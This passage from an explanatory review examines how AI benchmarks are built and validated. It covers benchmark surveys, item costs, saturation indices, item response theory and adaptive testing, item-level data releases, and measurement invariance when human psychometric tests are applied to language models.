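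Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what their benchmark is meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about four papers in ten have a widely accepted definition. Of the benchmarks, 38.2% took items from human examinations or other existing sources, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks (some did both). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

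Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The review counted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of realistic programming tasks or an argument that the design captures what users want. Much of this would be evidence from test content, one of the five sources of validity evidence in the *Standards*. Of the papers, 35.2% compared their results with those of a similar benchmark, and 32.4% compared them with human performance.

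The survey leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, so it can't show how those compare. It also found good practice, for example in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its questions were newly written, human annotators tested them before release, and its makers reported how much scores varied between runs. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but are more doubtful about using it to support claims about logical reasoning.

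In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. They then scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, and GPQA had 11.0. For 14 benchmarks, the makers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Seventeen lacked an easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results.

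The BetterBench score mainly measures whether a benchmark's makers followed good practice in building it. All criteria have equal weight, so commenting the code counts as much as defining the ability being tested. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would take experts in each field. GPQA's higher score therefore shows that its makers designed and documented it more carefully, but not that it measures scientific ability better.

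*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. It includes only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so it can't show how common each problem is. It is more useful as a collection of possible explanations.

### What the missing steps would cost

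The most obvious explanation for the missing steps is cost. At NAEP's average of $3,700 for writing and reviewing an item, 1,000 items would cost $3.7 million before any pilot test, and MMLU's 14,079 test questions would have cost about $52 million. The table compares NAEP's prices with other figures.

| Basis | Cost per item | Cost of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP, writing and review only | $3,700 | $3.7 million |
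| NAEP, including pilot tests and rejected items | about $80,000 | about $80 million |
| Other testing programmes, including pilot tests | a few hundred dollars to $3,000 | up to $3 million |
| FrontierMath, outside estimate | $400–2,000 | $400,000–2 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam, prizes only | $200 | $200,000 |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its estimate in the table is a rough guess by an outsider, flying buttress, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who worked from job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem and assumed about 1,000 problems. The HLE organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions. That figure excludes the cost of staff and reviewers, and the offer of co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question probably also attracted many contributors.

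NAEP's cost per item is a misleading guide to what a benchmark would have to spend, because most of it goes on trying the item out on pupils. A benchmark maker can try items on models instead, usually for much less. At the prices of ordinary testing programmes, 1,000 reviewed and piloted items would cost about as much as the FrontierMath estimate. A lack of money probably explains why a group of students and academics in 2020 collected free questions instead of commissioning new ones, but it is a weaker excuse for well-funded projects today.

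Benchmark makers could also buy fewer items. A typical NAEP assessment has about 200, according to the National Academies. For a model that answers 80% correctly, a test of 200 independent items has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a test with MMLU's 14,079 items. The larger test can distinguish models with very close scores, but only if errors in the test don't favour one model over another.

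Cost is an even weaker explanation for why the least expensive steps are missing. Defining the construct mostly takes thought. Calculating a standard error costs almost nothing, yet 84% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Little time and few test-takers

A benchmark can also become too easy before its makers have had time to study it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks and found it in 29, more often in older ones. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. If R is the result, their saturation index is

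S = e^(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the leading models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 items. Their formula treats this as a test of 100 items and gives an index of about 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 items, the index would be practically zero. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated changed much less. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of benchmarks are saturated.

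Benchmark makers report that models can improve faster than a benchmark can be built. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. Examination bodies rarely have this problem, because next year's pupils are about as able as this year's. NAEP can therefore reuse its items and spread the cost of a slow pilot over many years.

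Careful work on a benchmark may still be worthwhile. Burnham thinks GPQA became saturated only in winter 2025, about two years after its creation, although new reasoning models had by then saturated some mathematics benchmarks almost at once. Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, but they warn that differences in age confound some of their comparisons, including those between methods of building the data. Burnham recommends testing a small sample on current models before building the rest, a kind of pilot test that takes little time.

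The shortage of test-takers is a more serious obstacle, at least for calibration. The main results for MMLU and HLE each cover eight models, whereas at least 1,000 students answer each new SAT item. If an item had an observed discrimination of 0.20, the SAT's cut-off, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.59 to 0.79 with eight test-takers and from about 0.14 to 0.26 with 1,000. The estimate from eight test-takers would therefore be almost useless for deciding whether to keep the item.

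Eight models may also provide less information than eight unrelated people. Four of the models in the MMLU results were versions of GPT-3 that differed in size, and the three smaller ones scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. On HLE, an item that every model fails has no measurable discrimination. Hundreds of capable, unrelated language models did not exist in 2020, so a larger budget would not have solved the problem. Makers could re-examine the items once more models exist, but the benchmark may be close to saturation by then.

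But people could have taken pilot tests even when models were scarce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours of mathematics, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes, to find out how well people do on such problems. At that rate, 1,000 participants would cost $150,000 before prizes, though finding that many people who can solve such problems would be harder than paying them. A shortage of test-takers also does not prevent anyone from checking answer keys or writing a framework.

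### Careers, marketing and responsibility

If benchmark makers skip easy steps as well as laborious ones, they may have little incentive to take either. Eriksson and colleagues collect several arguments for this. Machine-learning researchers gain more status from building models than from working on data. Those who write about benchmarks often treat the questions as secondary because their papers are mainly about methods. One study in the review examined 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority came into wide use. A researcher who spends a long time validating a benchmark is therefore unlikely to see it widely used, whereas a new dataset can lead to a publication straight away.

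This explanation fits the pattern of missing steps, but the evidence for it is mostly observation and argument. Nobody has compared researchers who work under different incentives. Reuel and colleagues assume a simpler explanation, that benchmark makers don't know what good practice looks like, which would also account for the missing standard errors. If they are right, a checklist could fix much of the problem, but it may not get researchers to do the slow steps if career rewards are the main cause.

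AI companies care about benchmarks because a high score helps to sell a model. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Companies seem less interested in the quality of the benchmarks they cite. According to Reuel and colleagues, the announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both MMLU and GPQA without mentioning GPQA's higher quality, so its makers got no visible credit for their extra care.

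Commercial interest can also lead companies to pay for better questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns those problems and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. This is a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's own models would take the test, but it is not a reason to leave out reviews or pilots. There is good evidence that companies use scores for marketing, but much weaker evidence that this causes benchmark makers to skip steps.

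The remaining difference is that no common authority is responsible for validating AI benchmarks. NAEP, by contrast, has a federal agency to run it, and its policy is set by the independent board that extended the schedule for the proposed national test. It costs about $175.2 million a year, according to the National Academies' *Nation's Report Card Assessment Should Make Changes to Contain Costs*. Reuel and colleagues found that AI developers could report whichever benchmarks they chose without giving a reason. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but Eriksson and colleagues conclude that regulators still need a standard way of telling which benchmarks to trust.

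An exam provider need not be a public agency. The College Board is private, but it offers the same test year after year, so it still has to deal with a faulty item. Most benchmark makers can move on once their paper is out. An organisation that continues to maintain a benchmark can do some of the missing review after release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, all of which had been in use in the previous version.

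## The case for applying psychometric methods to benchmarks

MMLU's first published results covered eight models, far too few to calibrate its items. Public leaderboards now hold answers from hundreds or even thousands of models to the same questions, so benchmark makers could calibrate items much as the College Board does for the SAT. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a broad case for doing so in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*. Two of them, Patrick Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu, work at the Educational Testing Service, where Messick developed his account of validity.

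### What a plain average hides

Zhuang and colleagues object to the percentage score because it counts every item equally. In a medical benchmark, one item may be answerable through common sense while another requires specialist knowledge. Some items separate models of almost equal ability, and others barely separate good models from bad ones.

Suppose four items all have difficulty 0, but two have a discrimination of 2 and the other two only 0.5. Model G answers only the two high-discrimination items correctly, and model H only the two low-discrimination ones, so both score 50%. If abilities among models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is about 0.5 for G and −0.5 for H, because success on a high-discrimination item is much stronger evidence of ability. These estimates depend on accurate discrimination values, which someone must first estimate from other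 models' answers.

Calibration also makes results comparable when models have answered different questions. Zhuang and colleagues imagine a medical AI system that scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, and they share some items or the same models have taken both, an analyst can put all the items on one scale and estimate a single ability for the system.

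The third argument is that psychometric methods could make testing cheaper. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took over 4,000 hours of processor time, or $10,000 through a paid service. If a few dozen well-chosen items gave nearly the same information, developers could test models far more often.

Item response theory requires that success on some items predict success on others, but it does not assume that a model thinks like a person. Zhuang and colleagues argue that language models meet this requirement because they share an architecture, a training method and probably much of their training data. They add that the items that are hard for models often differ from those that are hard for people, so difficulty should be estimated for the group being tested. They leave open whether human psychometrics will fully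 apply to AI or whether AI needs its own "machine psychometrics".

### Adaptive testing step by step

An adaptive test, such as the American licensing exam for nurses, picks each question in light of the test-taker's earlier answers. Applied to AI models, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calibrate the items on the answers of earlier models.
2. Start from an ability estimate, usually the average, 0.
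3. Give the unused item with the greatest Fisher information at the current estimate.
4. Re-estimate ability from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit.

Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow the estimate of ability. For the Rasch model it is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. It peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and falls to 0.09 when P is 0.9, because a nearly certain answer does little to narrow the estimate. If items also differ in discrimination a, the information is a²P(1 − P), so an item with a = 2 gives as much information as four items with a = 1 at the same P.

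Suppose a bank has Rasch items of difficulty −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Before the first answer, the tester assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable ability θ is then the value at which

θ = (number of correct answers) − (sum of P over the items answered).

The standard error is roughly 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the starting assumption.

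| Step | Estimate before | Difficulty of item | P | Information | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.249 | Right | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.246 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.76 |

At step 2, the item of difficulty 2 would have given only 0.140 units of information, because a model with an ability of 0.40 would probably fail it. After three answers the estimate is still very rough. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 10.1 units of information from the answers, which requires at least 41 Rasch items, though 11 perfectly matched items with a = 2 would be enough. If a model is so strong that it has a 90% chance of answering even the hardest Rasch items correctly, the same precision takes 113 of them.

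### How well shorter tests work

Early work shortened benchmarks without adapting them to each model. In 2024, Polo and colleagues published tinyBenchmarks, which includes a 100-item version of MMLU. They fitted an IRT model to earlier results, grouped similar items and kept representative items from each group. According to Zhuang and colleagues, those 100 items, fewer than 1% of MMLU, were enough to estimate models' full scores accurately.

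In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (*Intelligence*, 2025), Gignac and Ilić used standard item selection to cut benchmarks with thousands of questions to about 60 each. They report reliabilities between 0.959 and 0.989, comparable to those of good intelligence tests.

Such high figures are easier to reach when the models tested differ widely. On 60 independent items, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, this error gives a reliability of about 0.96. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same error gives a reliability of about 0.48. A 60-item test can therefore rank a mixed group of models well but be a poor way to choose between the best two.

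Adaptive selection should help most when the test is short. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this on six language models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 other models, then compared adaptive tests with random selections of items. The table shows one of their measures, the average distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to test the same ability, so lower is better.

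| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 50 or more items, most of the improvement comes from replacing the percentage with an ability estimate. Adaptive selection does more to keep scores steady during training. On 100-item tests, a measure of how much scores jumped between successive points in training was 19.8 for random items with percentage scores, 17.8 for random items with ability estimates and 6.1 for the adaptive test. tinyBenchmarks did worse than random selection, at 30.5, which supports an earlier criticism that short tests based on IRT give unstable results. Hofmann and colleagues reply that the instability came from giving every model the same items.

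The agreement between benchmarks is convergent evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Models tend to improve at many things during training, so two benchmarks could rank the stages of training similarly even if they tested different abilities. To rule this out, benchmarks of the same ability would have to agree with each other clearly more than they agree with benchmarks of other abilities.

An adaptive test can use fewer items both because it selects them adaptively and because it accepts a less precise score. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a secret bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. In their simulations, adaptive selection needed an average of 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89. Stopping at that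 level of precision therefore saved about 97% of the items even with random selection, and adaptive selection saved about a third of the rest.

The shortage of models for calibration also doesn't affect the medical bank, because more than 40,000 students had already answered its questions. When Zheng and colleagues gave 38 models both the full bank and an adaptive test, the adaptive test took 37 questions on average and cut the time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. The ability estimates from the two tests correlated at 0.988. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, needed 73 questions, because its estimated ability was above 2 and the hardest question had a difficulty of only 1.44.

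Both sets of estimates use item properties calculated from students' answers, so their agreement can't show whether those properties also hold for AI models. A correlation of about 0.83 with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions is better evidence that the test measures medical knowledge. Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is surprising, because several neighbouring models differed by 0.01 or less and the test's standard error was about 0.3. The result needs an independent check.

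Adaptive selection does not always beat random selection. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026) applied Hofmann's method to six benchmarks that test whether models behave safely or hold dangerous knowledge. They calibrated the items on some models and tested the method on ten others, and they repeated this with at least 70 random splits of the models. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to rank models with a correlation of 0.90 to the full benchmark's ranking, and how well the same number of random items did.

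| Benchmark | Total items | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

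On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90. The adaptive test may have failed there because of poor calibration, since only 19 models were available to estimate two properties for each of thousands of items. But the biology benchmark also had only 19 models, and adaptive selection did slightly better than random selection on it.

A ranking with a rank correlation of 0.90 can also contain many mistakes. If ten models were ranked and each pair swapped places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. That accuracy may be good enough for a quick check during development, but not for deciding which of two leading models is safer.

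Spagliardi and colleagues also find that ability estimates separate models whose plain scores are bunched near the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart in ability. Much of that gap comes from the ability scale, which stretches differences near the top. With 1,000 items, the plain scores already separate the two models, at about 43 unsafe answers to one.

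The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) stops testing when models are far enough apart to rank with a chosen level of confidence. Using 2% of the full testing budget, it reached a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.75 with the full ranking, 0.13 above random sampling. If there are no ties, this means it put about 87% of pairs of models in the same order as the full ranking, while random sampling did so for about 81%.

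Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, survey 119 papers on shortened benchmarks and find no share of items that is always safe to remove. They point out that when two models are very close, a test that stops only once it can separate them may need almost the whole benchmark. They also note that random sampling can remain competitive when new models are much better than those used for calibration. With adaptive tests, testers also can't run all the items at once, and models that answer different items are harder to compare directly.

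Supporters also claim that an ability estimate from IRT is a better measure than the percentage score, even when a model answers every item. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% to 31% of the models by more than ten places. Ten places is a small move among 3,000 models, and the change alone does not show which ranking is better.

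Li and colleagues also checked how well different IRT models fitted the answers. Their own model fitted acceptably on all five benchmarks, but the IRT model behind tinyBenchmarks, which estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models, fitted very badly. An IRT model can therefore predict total scores well without its ability estimates being meaningful. Researchers should check the fit before reporting abilities, as the College Board does for the SAT.

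### Publishing every answer

All these methods require data on which model got which item right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should publish these data whenever law and ethics allow. It proposes that each release include the items, the exact input and settings, the model's responses and the score for each response. Every benchmark run already produces this information, but evaluators usually publish only the total score.

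To show that a common format is workable, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. The datasets with the most models have enough for useful item statistics, even though many of the models are related.

They used the archive to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version with more answer options and expert review that was meant to be harder and less noisy. They compared 567 MMLU items, answered by 66 models from before November 2023, with 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. Discrimination here is the classical correlation, not the IRT parameter a.

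| Average success on the item | MMLU: items | MMLU: mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro: items | MMLU-Pro: mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Across all these items, mean discrimination is about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model got the same score. MMLU-Pro has higher mean discrimination at every level of difficulty, although the gap at 40–60% could be due to chance and the last row has only two MMLU items. The table also shows that MMLU-Pro is becoming saturated, since more than a third of its items have an average success rate of at least 80%.

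The figures fit the aims of MMLU-Pro's makers, but they come from different models for each benchmark. Many of the older models may have been guessing on hard MMLU items, which would lower discrimination regardless of the items' quality. Jiang and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro statistics barely changed when they varied the set of models or left out any one developer. That makes those statistics more trustworthy, but measuring how much of the difference comes from the items would require running the same models on both benchmarks.

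Publishing all this risks contamination, because developers could train on the released questions and answers, deliberately or by accident. Jiang and colleagues reply that known benchmark items are easier for developers to remove from their training data, and that outsiders can use the responses to look for signs of cheating. The first reply assumes that developers want to remove the items. The safeguards they propose are more convincing. Benchmark makers could hold back some items, give access only to registered researchers or delay publication. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards would work.

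Makers of secret benchmarks could also publish a table of each model's right and wrong answers, with a number in place of each question. Outsiders could calibrate the benchmark from this table alone, estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination without seeing its text, though someone with access would still have to read any suspicious question.

The other objection is that a release requirement would create extra work. Jiang and colleagues point out that evaluators would have to convert the results to a common format, check them and upload them, but would not have to run any model again. Software can do part of the conversion. This is little work compared with writing or reviewing items. Maintaining a shared archive is harder, because someone has to pay for storage, correct errors and keep the format up to date for years. Jiang and colleagues suggest spreading these duties among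 several organisations under common standards, but concede that the archive would still need lasting funding.

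## The case for validating every claim about AI afresh

Item response theory can place a model on an ability scale before anyone has said what the ability is, because the calculation needs only a table of right and wrong answers. If a benchmark is called a reasoning test, readers will repeat the nominalistic fallacy by taking the estimated ability, θ, to be reasoning, even though its standard error shows only how precise the estimate is.

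Sühr, Dorner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented benchmark, IntelliBench, in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025, revised 2026). IntelliBench's questions are hard even for experts, and its makers say it measures general intelligence. Their evidence is that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks do well on this one too. But if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, agreement with them is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All of them might reflect little more than the amount of computation that went into training each model. Better item statistics can't show whether IntelliBench measures intelligence, because items that track training computation could have excellent discrimination.

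Critics who reason this way want anyone who makes a claim about an AI system to define the ability in question and collect evidence for the claim from AI systems. They do not accept the reputation of a human examination or a well-calibrated set of items as a substitute.

### No dataset stands for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They compare the museum to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks meant to test general language understanding. Researchers had treated both benchmarks as milestones towards general ability.

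GLUE's developers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and file format. They ended up with two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. ImageNet also had a coverage problem, with about 45% of its photographs coming from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Even so, Microsoft called it a milestone "toward general AI" when one of its models passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021.

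Raji and colleagues stress that any dataset is finite, but a finite test can support conclusions about more than it contains. The SAT's mathematics section supports conclusions about far more mathematics than it includes because the College Board first listed what the section should cover, and its items are a sample of that content. Nobody has written such a list for "language understanding", and it isn't clear that anyone could. Raji and colleagues therefore want benchmarks for well-defined tasks, together with other methods such as audits and error analysis, rather than larger general benchmarks, which they compare to adding more rooms to the museum.

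### Why a human score may lose its meaning

The developers of a human examination have already defined its construct and validated the test, but Sühr and colleagues argue that this work covers only the population it was done on. Developers choose a construct that describes how people differ, and calibrate the items on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not come from that group, so although it will still get a score, that score cannot be assumed to mean what it would for a person.

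The score can be wrong because the items relate differently to the construct in models, or because the construct itself may not describe how models differ. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of processing speed, which psychologists use as an indicator of intelligence in people. Smaller language models are usually faster than larger ones, but people don't consider them more intelligent for that reason.

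Measurement invariance is the property that would allow a test to move from people to models. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple factor model, which describes the score X on item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

Here ξ is the trait, α_i is the expected score when the trait is at zero, and λ_i, the factor loading, is how much the score rises for each unit of the trait. Everything else that affects the answer goes into ε_i. In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith defined invariance by the condition

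F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of scores and g is any group. Once an analyst knows a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing the group should add nothing to the prediction of the answers.

Suppose an item has α = 3 for everyone, but a loading of 0.6 for people and 0.2 for models. At a trait level of 2, a person would score 4.2 on average and a model 3.4. An analyst who applied the human equation to the model's 3.4 would put its trait level at about 0.67 instead of 2. If both loadings were 0.6 but α were 3.5 for models, the same equation would overestimate every model's trait level by about 0.83.

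Psychometricians usually test invariance in stages. They check that the same factor model fits each group, then require equal loadings across groups, then equal intercepts (α), and finally equal residual variances. If the fit becomes clearly worse at some stage, invariance fails there.

### Personality questionnaires as a test case

Sühr and colleagues give an example of a failure using one item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire on five personality traits. The item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive, and it should load strongly on open-mindedness and only weakly on the other four traits. The table compares the item's loadings in a sample of 470 people with those from 100 runs of GPT-4.

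| Trait | Loading, people | Loading, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation among people. In GPT-4 it accounts for about 6%, and so does neuroticism.

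The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the human loadings describe differences between people, whereas GPT-4's describe differences between runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers might not show the usual five traits either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The example is more useful as an illustration of how to check for invariance than as evidence that models fail the check.

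An earlier experiment produced more variation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer as 100 characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day. They measured how well the expected structure of personality fitted the answers. On the index in the table, 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Coefficient alpha is the measure of internal consistency that Lee and Harris discuss.

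| Test-takers | Coefficient alpha | Fit, each trait alone | Fit, each trait with three facets | Fit, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and, in two of the three columns, the worst fit. A researcher who looked only at alpha would think the questionnaire worked better on Llama 2 than on people. But the human answers don't reach 0.95 either (and the last human figure comes from a different questionnaire). On the simplest structure, GPT-4 does about as well as people. The difference is clearest when each trait is split into facets, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion. Splitting the traits improves the fit for people and makes it much worse for GPT-4. No structure fitted any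 of the models acceptably, so the researchers could not go on to the later stages of invariance testing.

Part of the trouble was that the models tended to agree with any statement they were given, even both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". In a separate experiment, the 2023 study compared answers to directly worded and reversed items on a five-point scale. A test-taker who always agreed strongly would have a bias of 4. The average among about a million people was close to 0, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and the other two models 1.5. GPT-4's bias was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but well within the human range.

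This tendency can make a model's average scores look human by accident. On a scale with equal numbers of direct and reversed items, a model that always strongly agrees scores 5 on the direct items and 1 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. Finding that a model's personality scores resemble those of people therefore shows very little.

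All three models are long out of date, and newer ones may answer more consistently. A bigger limitation for judging benchmarks of knowledge is that a personality questionnaire has no right answers. A habit of agreeing distorts a self-report, but it doesn't help anyone pick the correct drug from five options. So although the experiments are good evidence against giving these questionnaires to these models, they are much weaker evidence against giving models a chemistry examination.

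For knowledge benchmarks, Sühr and colleagues rely mainly on argument. They point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it further on law, and nobody would say that this had made the model more generally intelligent. Invariance may therefore not hold between language models, which is a problem for psychometricians who calibrate items on thousands of models at once. Zhuang and colleagues observe that models share an architecture and much of their training data, which makes invariance more plausible but doesn't establish it.

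### From a loose idea to a score

If human constructs can't simply be borrowed, someone has to define new ones or show that the old ones apply. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose a way to do this, adapted from political science. It has four levels:

- the background concept, which is everything people may mean by a term;
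- the systematised concept, an explicit definition that links the term to things people can observe;
- the instrument, such as a set of questions with a scoring rule;
- the measurements, or scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes any group and any kind of insult. To define it, researchers might choose particular groups and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The instrument could be a team of trained readers who count each pattern, with a rule for adding up the counts.

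Keeping the levels apart helps to locate mistakes. A disabled reader might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition, whereas a software bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument. The reader can find the first fault without technical knowledge, but only if the researchers have written the definition down.

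Wallach and colleagues argue that benchmark makers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument, without first specifying what the concept means. MATH's makers describe their set of competition problems as a measure of problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath's makers refer to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. People cite both as tests of mathematical reasoning. Even if a psychometrician put the two benchmarks on one scale and estimated every model's position precisely, readers would still not know which of these abilities the scale represented.

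Critics disagree about what follows when the definition is missing. A benchmark that can't support a claim about reasoning may still support a narrower claim. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies the same four levels to mathematical ability, therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

### Matching the evidence to the claim

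In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the psychometrician Michael Kane (2013) describes his method for working out which claims a score can support. The investigator writes out every step from a test-taker's performance to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, names four inferences. Scoring turns a performance into a score. Generalisation uses the score to estimate how the test-taker would do across the test setting, beyond these particular items. Extrapolation extends that estimate to performance in the real world, and implications are the decisions that people base on the score. If one inference fails, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

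*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers whether a claim concerns something measurable or a construct, and how far the claim goes beyond what the benchmark tested. The further it goes, the more evidence it needs. The table adapts the paper's examples for GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | How far it goes beyond the test | Evidence that matters most |
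|---|---|---|
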